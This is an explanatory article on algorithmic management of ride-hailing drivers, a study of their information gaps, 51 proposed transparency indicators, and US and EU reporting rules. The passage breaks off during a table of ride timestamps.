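# Transparency reports for ride-hailing platforms: what they should contain and how to check them

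## How platforms manage drivers, and what drivers say they cannot see

A ride-hailing platform is a company whose app connects passengers with drivers. Uber is the largest in the world, and Lyft and Ola run similar services. In the United States, more than 36% of adults have used such an app and about 5% of workers have driven for one, according to figures in *Rideshare Transparency* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025). American drivers generally work as independent contractors and have no supervisor in the ordinary sense. Software offers them rides, sets their pay, awards bonuses, keeps their scores and plays a part in closing their accounts. Researchers call this use of software to do a manager's work "algorithmic management".

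Drivers see the outcome of each decision but little of what went into it. One proposed remedy is the transparency report, in which a platform regularly discloses, in a fixed format, data and descriptions that others can use to check its decisions. Each defined item in the report, such as the time a driver accepted a ride, is called an indicator. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues drew up a list of 51 indicators after asking drivers what information they lacked. The software's decisions during a single ride help explain why those items are on the list. The example below uses Uber because Uber describes its own system at some length.

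### One ride, from request to payment

The passenger enters a destination and the app quotes a price. *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, by Consumer Reports, found that Uber and Lyft quoted customers very different prices for the same trip. Uber says surge prices differ because of local supply and demand at the moment of the quote, and denies that a rider's identity or personal information affects them.

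In its early days, Uber matched each request with the closest free driver. It now waits a few seconds, gathers nearby requests and drivers into a batch, and pairs them to shorten the average wait. In a diagram in Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, with two passengers and two cars, batching cuts the total wait from 11 minutes (2 for one passenger and 9 for the other) to 8 (4 each). The driver closest to a passenger may therefore not get the offer, and cannot tell whether the reason was the batch, the driver's own record or something else. Uber says that location counts most, and that the type of car, airport queues and traffic also matter.

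The chosen driver receives an offer. Where Uber uses upfront fares, the screen shows the pay including any extra for high demand, the destination, and the time and distance to the pickup and to the drop-off, according to Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained*. The driver has a few seconds to accept or decline. The share of offers that a driver accepts is the acceptance rate. This step can produce two kinds of record. An offer record describes one offer to one driver, whether or not the driver accepted it. A ride record gives the times, distance, places, price and pay for one ride. If three drivers decline a request and a fourth accepts, there are four offer records and one ride record, and only the offer records show every driver who was offered the work.

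The pay for an offer depends on which of two pricing systems the area uses. A rate card is a published price per mile and per minute. At an invented rate of $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute, an 8-mile ride that takes 20 minutes pays $12, and the driver can check the sum afterwards. Under upfront pricing, an algorithm sets the driver's pay and the rider's price before the ride, without a published rate per mile or minute. Uber introduced upfront fares in some American cities in 2021 and planned to extend them to more in 2025. Uber says the factors include the time to the pickup, the time to the destination and demand at the destination, but it no longer posts the old rates. The pay rises if unexpected traffic makes the trip much longer, but typically stays the same if the driver finds a shortcut.

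During the ride, the app suggests a route, though drivers may use Google Maps or Waze instead. Drivers can also use the destination filter to ask for rides towards a chosen place, such as home.

Much of the argument about drivers' pay depends on the distinction between three kinds of logged-in time. Suppose a driver logs in for an hour, waits 20 minutes for an offer, drives 10 minutes to the pickup and carries the passenger for 30. The wait is available time. The drive to the pickup is dispatch time, which starts with the offer under some laws and with its acceptance under others, and ends early if somebody cancels. The ride is passenger time. The utilisation rate, the share of logged-in time spent with a paying passenger, is 50%, or 67% under rules that also count dispatch time. In Britain the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a driver's working time includes the wait. Uber still pays only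 for dispatch and passenger time, as Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, so a larger pool of waiting drivers costs it nothing.

The platform then divides the rider's payment. Part of it may be a pass-through, which reimburses the driver for a cost of the ride, such as a toll. The take rate is the share of the payment that the platform keeps, and it depends on what is counted in the payment. If a rider pays $30, and $3 goes to the driver for a toll, $18 to the driver as pay and $9 to the platform, the take rate is 30%, or 33% if the toll is excluded. In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Binns and colleagues explain that since Uber brought dynamic pricing to London in early 2023, the rider's price and the driver's pay have moved independently, and Uber's share has varied from trip to trip. Uber's *How can pricing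 serve riders and drivers?* confirms that its fee varies and says the fee falls to zero when the driver earns at least as much as the rider pays.

### Bonuses, scores and the threat of removal

Other decisions apply to many rides. A surge is extra pay in a busy area. Uber raises prices when requests outnumber available drivers in a small zone. It updates prices constantly, also uses forecasts to set them, and shows drivers a heat map of where prices are high. A boost, as Uber calls it, pays extra for trips that begin in a given zone during a given period.

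A quest is a bonus for completing a set number of rides in a set period. Uber's *Driver Promotions* gives the example of $100 for 30 trips over three days. Uber announced in *Quest Goals* (Giles, 2024) that quests would now depend on reaching an amount of earnings instead, and that surge pay would count towards the goal but tolls and passengers' tips would not. Not every driver gets every promotion. Uber says availability depends on factors including demand, holidays, city events and the driver's star rating.

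That star rating is the average of the scores passengers gave on the driver's past 500 trips. Uber leaves out low scores for things beyond the driver's control, such as traffic or a bad GPS route. The star rating, acceptance rate, cancellation rate and a safe-driving score together help determine which of four tiers the driver is in: Blue, Gold, Platinum or Diamond.

For years the tiers mostly brought perks such as discounts on petrol, but they now also affect pay and matching. Under the scheme that Uber (2026) began to introduce in American cities in February, drivers at Gold and above earn 5% more than Blue drivers on most trip fares and receive more exclusive requests. They also get priority when several drivers ask for the same trip on Trip Radar, a shared screen of nearby requests. In some places the tier also affects what drivers can see before they accept a trip. In New Zealand Uber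 has shown a trip's duration and direction in advance only to drivers in the upper three tiers who accept at least 85% of offers, and in Hong Kong it applies the same threshold. Drivers who decline poor offers may therefore receive fewer offers later, or see less information about them.

Deactivation means closing or blocking a driver's account. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) uses the word only for a permanent loss of access, while some laws also count temporary blocks longer than a set period, such as 72 hours. When Uber deactivates a driver, it sends a message with the reason and a button to request a review, and a person takes part in every appeal. Uber's policy for Colorado (2026) also offers such a review for blocks of more than seven days that drivers cannot resolve themselves, except in the most serious cases.

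### Three kinds of disclosure

Uber already discloses a fair amount, in different forms. The debate about transparency goes wrong when people treat these forms as interchangeable.

The offer screen, the receipt and the deactivation message give one driver information about one ride or decision. A notice, such as Uber's web page on matching, describes an algorithm to the public in general terms. A transparency report is periodic, covers the whole platform, and contains figures as well as descriptions. In Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, twelve organisations asked three delivery companies for a public register of algorithms, which is a set of notices, and for the main reasons behind every algorithmic decision, which is information for the worker concerned. A company could grant both requests without publishing any figures about its workforce.

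Upfront pricing increased one form of transparency and reduced another. Before it, most drivers learned the destination and fare only after accepting a trip. Afterwards they saw both in advance, which Uber presented as a gain in transparency. But drivers told The Markup for *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) that they had lost the published rates they used to estimate what a trip should pay. Some also reported lower earnings overall. An Uber spokesperson said that long trips would pay less and short ones should pay more.

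Explainability is whether a driver can find out, after a decision, which facts led to it. Predictability is whether a driver can tell beforehand, within a useful margin, what work and pay to expect. An upfront fare makes pay predictable for the next half hour, but less so for the next week. Binns and colleagues studied the records of 258 British drivers and found that, after dynamic pricing was introduced, one could no longer predict a trip's pay from earlier trips of similar length and time of day.

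*Call for Transparency in Rideshare Platform Operations*, a policy memo by Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2024), gives two reasons not to rely on adding information to the offer screen. First, drivers have only seconds to accept an offer, often while driving, and more figures would overload them at a dangerous moment. Second, information about single tasks does not help drivers plan months of work, because to form a routine they need to reflect on data that remains available. Uber (2025) has since redesigned the offer card to give drivers more time and more information, which weakens the first reason somewhat. The second still holds, although drivers do keep receipts of their own trips.

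A receipt does not show drivers how their offers compare with others. Uber says it monitors conditions second by second so that every offer a driver gets is as good as the ones the driver misses. This may be true, but drivers cannot check it, however long an offer stays on the screen, because they never see the missed offers or what the platform offered other drivers nearby. To compare pay before and after dynamic pricing, Binns and colleagues had to pool more than 1.5 million trips from drivers who had each used their legal right to obtain their own data.

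Article 9 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their automated decisions, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's behaviour affects the outcome. Platforms do not have to disclose their formulas, according to the legal literature reviewed in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026). Uber's matching page names several factors but ranks only location, and it warns that the company may test functions and prices in ways the page does not describe. Even a full and honest notice of this kind would not show readers whether the software behaves as described. Checking that requires data on outcomes, which a periodic report would add.

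### The study behind the list of indicators

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues at Princeton, the University of Colorado Boulder and Penn State studied what information drivers lack. They combined a small, detailed study with a very large but shallow one.

For the small study, the lead author interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers in person in November and December 2023, most of them within 100 miles of Princeton. The least experienced had given 500 rides over two months, and another had given 23,000 over seven years. Each driver went through ten printed screenshots of the Uber driver app, from the ride offer to the fare breakdown, ratings and tier scheme. They circled whatever left them uncertain and wrote down what they would have liked to know. The interviews lasted about an hour and a half, and two researchers sorted the transcripts into themes. Drivers had trouble with four features of the app: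 promotions, fares, routes and task allocation (who gets which ride).

For the large study, the team used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to analyze 65,377 posts and 1,392,776 comments written between 2019 and 2022 on the Reddit forums r/uberdrivers and r/lyftdrivers. They gave the model five posts at a time, with their comments, and prompted it to list the drivers' concerns in each batch. It listed 58,728, which they had it sort into transparency, predictability, safety, fairness and "other". With two more prompts, they had the model find the five most common complaints under each of the four named headings and count them. The researchers then selected the 31,340 complaints related to transparency and grouped them under the four features from the interviews.

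| Feature | Concerns on Reddit | Most frequent complaint | What the interviewed drivers wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotions | 11,490 (37%) | Understanding and qualifying for bonuses and quests (6,679) | How promotions work and what it takes to qualify |
| Fares | 9,083 (29%) | How the platform calculates fares (7,202) | A full breakdown of earnings, fees and the customer's payment |
| Task allocation | 7,221 (23%) | How algorithms assign rides and determine earnings (2,765) | Explanations after the event |
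| Routes | 3,546 (11%) | Poor pay for long pickups and waits (1,429) | Fuller place information and more time to decide |

(An appendix to the paper swaps the totals for fares and routes. The individual complaints add up to the figures given here.)

Promotions drew the most complaints. The surge map marks busy areas in red without clear boundaries, so one driver interviewed could not tell where to wait to earn the extra money. Another had learned not to chase a $19 surge, expecting it to fall to $8 before arrival. A third called quests deceptive, saying that a $200 offer for 40 rides paid nothing to drivers who had already earned $200 from those rides. Uber describes a quest as money on top of fares, and Giles lists "earnings guarantees" separately, so this driver may have mistaken a guarantee for a quest. If so, the mistake supports the complaint that promotions are unclear, but not the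 charge that they are deceptive. Experienced drivers mostly coped by ignoring promotions and looking for dependable work, such as airport trips.

Drivers' complaints about fares differed between the two pricing systems. A driver with a rate card had to multiply miles and minutes in the few seconds before the offer lapsed, and admitted being unable to do so. Another, with upfront fares, knew the sum in advance but then earned about $13 for a ride that took an hour in traffic. Several wanted both: the total before the ride, and afterwards the distance, the time and the rate for each, so that they could judge whether the pay was fair. Drivers also complained about platform fees. One had expected the company to keep 10% and reckoned that it kept more than 30%. Drivers have difficulty finding out what passengers pay. In Britain, according to Binns and colleagues, the Uber app does not show drivers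 this amount and the company forbids them to ask passengers; since December 2024 Uber has given drivers a weekly average of its share, but no figure for each trip.

Drivers made fewer complaints about routes, and these had more to do with safety. Offers arrive while drivers are at the wheel, in one case on a bridge at about 60 miles an hour, and most give them less than ten seconds to answer. Addresses were often incomplete, which is a particular problem in New Jersey, where two towns can share a name. One driver set the app to accept every offer automatically, to watch the road and protect the acceptance rate, but ended up with long drives for little money. As a remedy, two drivers sketched a button on the screenshots that would hold an offer until the car had stopped. Drivers also had a low opinion of the destination filter, and one who lived near Philadelphia said it might send him to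 New York.

Drivers knew least about task allocation and speculated about it most. They believed that acceptance rates, cancellations and ratings affected the quality of their offers, but they could not prove it. One woman was wary of some neighbourhoods late at night but kept the trips because she feared that cancelling would damage her record. A Black driver wondered whether passengers' prejudices lowered his ratings and therefore worsened his offers. A third driver had compared two phones and seen different pay for the same distance, and a fourth brought screenshots of two rate cards that applied on either side of a New Jersey highway. Drivers wanted to know how their scores affected matching, and they did not want cancellations made for safety to count against them.

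Some of this guesswork was right, or has since become right. In 2023 drivers only suspected that their scores affected the trips they were later offered. Uber now advertises such a link in cities with the new tier scheme. The strength of the effect is less clear, since "priority" can mean anything from a tie-break to a large share of the good trips.

### How much weight the findings bear

The interviews provide a list of problems but don't measure how common each one is, as Nagaraj Rao and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted detail, and judged that nine drivers were enough for the same themes to recur. All nine worked in one part of the United States, where drivers lack the employment rights that some other countries give them. The researchers leave open whether drivers with a guaranteed wage would ask for the same information.

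The Reddit figures also come from an unrepresentative sample of drivers. People go to such forums to complain, and those who post are probably more male, more comfortable with technology and more opinionated than drivers in general. Many immigrant drivers will not be posting in English. The model also merged similar complaints within each batch, so the 6,679 concerns about quests and bonuses are entries on the model's lists, not counts of drivers or comments.

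The model also made mistakes. The researchers read a sample of 125 posts and 2,511 comments and compared their findings. The model caught 78% of the concerns they found, but only 55% of the concerns it listed were also on their list. They consider this tolerable because a later step moved most of the extra concerns into "other". That step agreed with human labels in 74 cases out of 100, and the final count agreed in 82. Errors of this size could hardly erase the gap between promotions and routes, but they might well change the order of the less common complaints, some of which number only a few hundred.

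A more serious problem is that the researchers' first prompt told the model to look for complaints about missing information on the platforms' algorithms, so the results cannot show whether drivers mind the secrecy more than, say, the low pay. Complaints about secrecy also overlap with complaints about pay. The sample comment for the largest complaint category, opaque fare calculation, comes from a driver who took a $30 ride to the middle of nowhere and drove back unpaid. That driver seems to have understood the fare but disliked it. One of the interviewed drivers also tied the complaints to pay, saying that most of these issues would go away if pay followed miles and minutes fairly.

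The researchers also emphasise the agreement between the interviews and the forums. Some of this agreement comes from the study's design, since they took the screenshots from the same two forums and sorted the Reddit complaints under headings from the interviews. They disclose that they all favour more transparency and that one of them drives for Uber part-time. The team also helped to shape Colorado's 2024 law on ride-hailing transparency, as Princeton CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success* describes.

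The study is still useful here despite these limitations. A list of indicators has to cover what drivers need to know, so whether a problem exists matters more than whether it makes up 9% or 12% of complaints. But the percentages are a poor guide to which indicators deserve priority.

### From complaints to 51 indicators

The drivers mostly asked for a better app. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues doubt that the companies will build one unprompted, because platforms profit from knowing more than their drivers. They turned some of the drivers' requests into a proposed reporting requirement for platforms that meet any of four criteria, such as using an algorithm to match drivers with riders. The requirement covers 51 indicators in four groups.

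The largest group, ride statistics, has 24 indicators that describe individual rides. One is the total amount the customer paid, which addresses the complaint about hidden fees when it is shown with the driver's pay for the same ride. The 11 driver statistics are averages and percentages for each location. They include the average utilisation rate, from which a driver could judge whether a city has too many cars for too few passengers. Nine indicators concern algorithmic management, including the list of input data that each model uses, from which a driver could learn whether the acceptance rate is used in matching. The last seven cover platform policies, and include the number of deactivations and appeals in each location and their outcomes.

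The indicators match drivers' complaints less closely than the grouping suggests. Deactivation was not among the ten screenshots or the four themes, but is on the list because of earlier research and drivers' campaigns. The hold button and the longer time to decide have no matching indicator, since publishing data cannot give drivers more time to consider an offer. Drivers were most uncertain about who gets which ride, but the ride statistics cover only the request, the acceptance and what followed. Declined offers are reflected only in an average acceptance rate for the whole location, so a driver could not use the list to test whether turning down one ride leads to worse offers afterwards.

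## Deciding who must report, to whom and how often

Uber already publishes a transparency report and chooses what goes into it. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026* describes how the company uses algorithms and AI in the United States, beginning with the 1.5 million trips an hour they support and the people they help reach medical appointments. According to earlier research cited by Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, companies that choose their own measures produce figures nobody can compare, and they have little reason to spend money on disclosure. The result can be "transparency washing", in which a show of openness diverts attention from a company's power.

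The researchers therefore want legislation. Their 51 indicators specify what a report should contain, but lawmakers must also decide which companies file it, who receives it, how many rides it covers, how often it appears and what happens to companies that do not comply.

### Which companies should report

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues would require a report from any ride-hailing platform that uses an algorithm, whether AI or simpler software, to do at least one of four things:

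1. set drivers' pay and vary it between rides of similar distance or duration;
2. match drivers with riders;
3. vary the platform's fee from ride to ride;
4. offer quests, challenges, bonuses or similar incentives that differ between drivers, for instance by location, length of service or demand.

Uber and Lyft meet all four criteria. Meeting one is enough to require a report, and nearly every ride-hailing app meets the matching criterion because it uses software to pair riders with drivers. Such an app would still have to report if it paid a flat published rate and kept a fixed fee, and it could not escape the duty by adjusting its pay formula or renaming a bonus.

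However, the criteria set no minimum size. A drivers' co-operative in a single city would have to report the same 51 indicators as Uber, with far fewer people to compile them. New York City applies its rules for "high-volume" services only to companies that dispatch more than 10,000 trips a day. The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers small firms too, but member states may let them update their figures once a year instead of every six months.

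Colorado's ride-hailing law has no size threshold, but it exempts some companies based on the kind of work they do. To qualify, a company must either have children as at least 75% of its riders or earn at least 90% of its revenue from contracts with schools or public bodies. It must also show drivers the destination and expected pay before they accept any ride, and at least 90% of its drivers must comply with certain rules of the state's utilities commission. Another Colorado law does set a size threshold, requiring companies with at least 20,000 rides a month to pay for new drivers' criminal record checks.

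Drivers on small platforms have the same questions as Uber's drivers, so lighter reporting duties for these platforms seem better than none. The European timetable is one way to lighten them. Another would be to excuse small firms only from publishing their figures, since data about a few dozen drivers could easily identify individuals.

### Who should receive the data

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-075*, signed in June 2024, made it the first American state to require disclosures specifically about platform fees and drivers' pay, according to Princeton CITP. Much of the law covers what companies must tell individual drivers and passengers. Since February 2025, companies have had to show drivers the pay, direction and estimated miles and minutes with every offer. After the ride, a single screen must show what the passenger paid, what the driver received and any tip, in larger type than anything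 else on it. Drivers must also get a copy that they can still open a year later, and a monthly summary of their pay, their miles and their available, dispatch and passenger time. Passengers must see the fare and the driver's pay before the app invites them to tip.

Direct disclosure does not depend on an official finding time to read a file. It may also win drivers allies. Mila Rostain, a student at Harvard Law School, argues on the OnLabor blog that drivers could enlist riders in their campaigns if people knew the platform's take rate. Passengers who don't know it may well assume that most of a high fare went to the driver.

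But each driver sees only their own rides, so somebody has to pool the records to compare drivers. The Empowering App-Based Workers Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make this easier. According to the National Employment Law Project's briefing *Transparency and Accountability in App-Based Work* (2025), the bill would let workers authorise an agent to receive everything the company must disclose to them, and the agent could combine the data of all who consent. Colorado's law contains no such arrangement. The Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *DATA Labor Rules* (2024) allow companies to send the ride copies and monthly summaries as downloadable data files, but do not require it. If the records come on screen or by email instead, a drivers' group would have to copy out the numbers.

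A regulator can receive data on all drivers, including details too sensitive to publish, and can order a company to correct its figures. It also needs staff to read the data. Colorado's legislature gave the state's labour division $164,741 for the law's first year, assuming the work would take one and a half additional employees. These staff had to deal with complaints, investigations and new rules before the first data arrived.

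Publishing the data lets researchers, journalists and drivers' organisations ask questions that the regulator has not thought of. New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission collects a record of every trip from the large platforms, including the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, and publishes the records monthly. Chicago also requires ride data from platforms and posts it on the city's public data portal, where one file covers trips from 2018 to 2022. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite Chicago as a precedent. They propose that the US Federal Trade Commission and local transport authorities either collect the data themselves or make platforms maintain it in a central database. Anybody could search the database by date, platform and place, through a website or an API. Platforms would keep the data for one year and public agencies for seven. Publication also increases the risk to privacy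 and trade secrets.

Colorado's approach falls between confidential filing and open publication. Companies send data every six months to the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics, and these filings are public records. Before releasing one, the division must notify the company, give it a chance to object, and remove anything that would identify drivers. The division says in its *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion #23B*, last updated in November 2025, that it will take these steps when somebody makes a request under the state's open records act. The law requires the division to post some other documents on its website, such as the budget of the organisation that supports deactivated drivers, but not the companies' data, so anyone who wants the data has to know that it exists and ask for it.

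In Article 17 of the Platform Work Directive, the European Union sends periodic figures to two audiences: national authorities and the representatives of people who work through platforms. For each member state, a platform must give them:

- the number of people working through it, broken down by how active they are, and their contractual or employment status;
- its general terms and conditions;
- the intermediaries with which it has contracts;
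- on request only, the average duration of activity, average weekly hours and average income of people who work through it regularly.

These figures describe the workforce as a whole and leave out individual rides, fares, take rates and deactivations. An official could use them to estimate whether regular drivers earn the minimum wage on average, though Article 17 does not make clear whether the hours include waiting for offers. The figures would not help explain a fall in pay. The authorities and representatives may ask for further details, and the platform must send a substantiated reply without undue delay. A union with a good analyst might learn a lot this way, but the right covers details "regarding any of the information provided", and a platform could argue that this excludes ride data.

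| Rule | Who receives the data | What the data cover | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado, individual disclosures | Drivers and passengers | Their own rides; for drivers, also totals of pay, time and miles | With each ride; totals monthly |
| Colorado, state filings | Labour division; others on request, after redaction | Deactivations, totals for every driver, and one ride in 1,000 | Half-yearly |
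| New York City | City regulator, then the public | Every ride on the large platforms | Published monthly |
| Chicago | City, then the public | Every ride | Published, with records from 2018 |
| EU directive, Article 17 | National authorities and workers' representatives | Size and status of the workforce, terms and intermediaries; average hours and income on request | Updated at least half-yearly; yearly for small firms where the state allows |

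None of these rules gives outsiders a record of the offers that drivers declined. That is also the largest gap in the 51 indicators. A ride-hailing law could borrow from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Affirmative Records Reporting Guide* (2024), written for companies covered by the city's minimum-pay ordinance for app-based workers. Each quarter, those companies submit a sample dataset, a summary of the offers they made, and a report that sorts offers by where they were accepted.

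### Every ride or a sample

Colorado requires companies to report only one in every thousand rides for which they dispatch a driver, or fewer if the director of the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics allows it. The director designs the sampling method, which must be representative and reproducible, in consultation with the companies. In November 2025, nine months before the first filings were due, the division had not yet issued its detailed guidance on them.

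A sample suits an agency with few staff and exposes fewer passengers' journeys if the data leak. It can support averages for the whole state but is of little use for comparing individual drivers. A driver who completes 1,000 rides in six months can expect about one of them to appear. Drivers in the interviews tried to use two phones to compare drivers leaving the same street at the same time, but the sample is very unlikely to include such a pair. New York and Chicago keep records of every ride, which allow a much closer comparison.

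The law also lets the director audit the sampling by requiring the total number of rides that the company dispatched, but this is a rather weak check. With that number, the director could tell whether the sample was too small, but not whether the company had left out its least flattering rides. To detect that, the director would have to repeat the draw from the full list. A lawmaker who prefers a sample could fix this by giving the regulator access to the full list or by having the regulator select the rides.

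The sample applies only to rides. For every driver who logged in during the half-year, companies must report earnings, miles and time, with tips, pass-throughs and bonuses listed separately from pay for rides. This part of the filing could be more useful than the sample, but it oddly omits the time drivers spent waiting. It includes miles for all three kinds of logged-in time but hours only for dispatch and passenger time, so the division cannot calculate a utilisation rate as a share of all logged-in time. The companies evidently have the waiting time, because each driver's monthly summary includes it.

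### Monthly, half-yearly or yearly

Companies in Colorado file by 1 August for January to June and by 1 February for July to December. Data on a ride taken on 2 January may therefore reach the division seven months later, and outsiders who request the data will wait longer. By then the company may have changed how it sets pay, and drivers will have decided whether to keep working under the old system without seeing the figures. More frequent reports shorten the delay but mean more work for companies and for whoever checks the files. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues want daily, weekly, monthly and yearly snapshots, which is realistic only if the data transfer is automatic.

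The reporting interval matters less if each ride has a date, because an analyst can then split a half-yearly file into weeks. Colorado's list for the sampled rides includes the time of day each ride began, but not the date. Unless the division's guidance adds the date, nobody will be able to tell from the sample whether pay fell in March or in May.

A law can also require a report when a particular event occurs. Under Article 17, platforms must update most of their information at least every six months, but they must update the information about their terms and conditions whenever they make a substantive change to those terms. The same approach would suit changes to pay formulas and bonus schemes, because drivers need to know about these soon after they happen, and monthly reports would contain nothing new in a year without changes.

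### What a company risks by not reporting

Colorado bases penalties largely on the number of people affected. A company that breaks the law may have to pay $1,000 in damages to each affected driver or passenger, and a fine of $100 per violation to the state. People can also sue the company themselves for the $1,000, any actual losses and a court order requiring it to comply. If they win, the company pays their legal costs.

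The Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics illustrates how it calculates damages and fines with an invented outage, in which a company's app fails for several hours to show drivers the screen they should see after a ride. Each affected driver receives $1,000, however many rides were affected, so an outage that hit 5,000 drivers would lead to $5 million in damages for the missing screen alone. If the same failure also stopped the monthly summaries, each driver who missed both would receive $2,000. The fine for the missing screen is $100 per ride, which the division may reduce to $100 per driver if the fault was accidental, quickly fixed and not recurring. The division may also write to the company first, and if the reply confirms an honest fault that the company promptly fixed, it orders no payment.

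Such penalties give companies good reason to keep the drivers' screens working. They suit the half-yearly filing less well, because no particular driver or passenger goes without information when a company files late with the state. The division's worked examples of penalties all concern notices to drivers. It could treat a missing file as one violation, with a fine of $100, or as one violation for each driver who should have been in it, which would make the fine $2 million for a company with 20,000 drivers. The division can also use its powers under other laws to fine companies that ignore its requests. A fixed fine for each day of delay would be easier to predict and enforce.

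The European Union's directive has two systems of penalties. Data protection authorities can fine platforms that break the rules on algorithms up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, which is the higher ceiling in the EU's general data protection law. For the periodic figures in Article 17, each member state sets its own penalties, which must be effective, dissuasive and proportionate to factors including the number of workers affected. A platform could face a very large fine for hiding how its software works and a small one for withholding its workforce figures. European regulators do impose large fines on platforms. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) notes that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

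### Colorado after the first deadline

Colorado's first half-yearly filings, covering January to June 2026, were due on 1 August. It is unclear whether every company met the deadline, or whether anyone outside the division has obtained the data. The second filings are due on 1 February 2027.

A 2026 bill, HB26-1273, nearly replaced the half-yearly timetable before it had begun. It would have made the filings annual and added airport fees, taxes and other charges to them. Its main purpose, as its title suggests, was to stop platforms from keeping more than 20% of the fare (Colorado General Assembly, *Transportation Network Company Maximum Percent Fare Retention*, 2026). The House passed it by 38 votes to 26 on 11 May, but a Senate committee rejected it by 6 votes to 3 the next day.

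The arguments that decided the vote had little to do with reporting. TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety but resist rules on drivers' fares* (2026) cites studies that found drivers now keep an average of 40% of fares. An Uber executive told legislators that about a quarter of the company's rides in Colorado lose money, and that prices would have to double under the bill. Opponents also pointed to a study of Seattle, where drivers earned less after the city raised their pay rates, because demand fell and more drivers competed for the rides. One senator who voted against the bill doubted it would have the effect its sponsors expected.

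Legislators argued over the division of fares less than three months before companies had to send the state a sample of rides showing what the passenger paid and what the driver earned on each. Legislators could have used those data to check the 40% figure directly, but Uber's claim only in part, because whether a ride loses money also depends on insurance and other costs that the sample leaves out. TSS Colorado expects the debate to return in 2027. If the cap is proposed again then, legislators could ask for the figures before debating it.

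Two other Colorado bills of 2026 add reports about safety and discrimination. One is HB26-1424, the Colorado General Assembly's *Transportation Network Company Consumer Protection* (2026), which Polis signed on 2 June. From 1 February 2027, companies must send yearly data on safety and discrimination incidents to the utilities commission, the attorney general and every member of the legislature. Each violation of the act carries a penalty of up to $1,500.

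HB26-1043, the Colorado General Assembly's *Transportation Network Company Discriminatory Practices* (2026), concerns drivers who refuse to carry a passenger, for example because of a service animal. Companies already report refusals once a year, and the bill would make the reports monthly. As introduced, it also required the commission to anonymise and publish them, and set a maximum penalty of $5,000. The legislature lowered the maximum fine for unlawful refusals to $1,300, according to TSS Colorado, and sent the bill to Governor Polis on 20 May. TSS Colorado expected him to sign it. Legislators were therefore willing to require figures on refusals more often than the figures on driver pay, which arrive twice a year.

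### The directive and the federal bill

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver survey reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch had named only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, perhaps because its law came late or because they had overlooked it.

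The other 23 countries were at different stages. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, according to Haász. About ten more had finished consultations or published work plans. France was drafting a law, but its labour minister had said it would be late. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A month earlier, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) noted that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had called on the federal government to present a draft before the deadline.

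The directive binds governments, so private companies in the late countries do not have to report the Article 17 figures until a national law requires it. In Germany, for example, a drivers' representative who asks Uber for average weekly hours cannot yet rely on that article. The national laws may also differ. If employers' organisations and unions jointly ask, a government may let them carry out the directive, and they may then agree on reporting arrangements that depart from Article 17. Unions expect some governments to weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026).

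On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, though this is slow. The Court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a 2019 directive on whistle-blowers.

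In the United States, the proposed Empowering App-Based Workers Act would require companies nationwide to send workers a weekly statement of their total pay, hours, hourly wage and, for ride-hailing, the average take rate. The statement would also show the pay offered for assignments the worker did not complete, which might include declined offers. Passengers would see the take rate on every receipt. Companies would also report to the Department of Labor and publish anonymised data on their own websites, according to NELP's *Federal Bill Would Level the Playing Field for Workers Managed by Digital Labor Platforms*. No existing American law requires ride-hailing companies nationwide to report to drivers, passengers, a regulator and the public. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

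## Recording each ride: times, distances and the division of the fare

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues propose 51 indicators, the first 24 of which describe a single ride: eight times, two distances, two places and twelve amounts of money. An analyst can use them to work out how long a driver spent on a ride and, with some difficulty, how much of the rider's money the platform kept.

### Eight times

The first eight indicators are timestamps. In the hypothetical ride below, the passenger asks for a car at 6:00 pm and gets out at 6:50.

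| No. | Indicator | Example | What an analyst can calculate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Passenger requests the ride | 6:00 | |
| 2 | Driver accepts | 6:01 | 1 minute to find a driver |
| 3 | Driver starts waiting for the passenger | 6:10 | 9 minutes' drive to the pickup |
| 4 | Driver stops waiting | 6:14 | 4 minutes' wait; 13 minutes of dispatch time in all |
| 5 | Ride starts | 6:14 | |
| 6 | Stop during the ride starts | 6:25 | |
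| 7 | Stop ends | 6:31 | 6 minutes' stop |
| 8 | Ride ends | 6:50 | 36 minutes of passenger time, including the stop |

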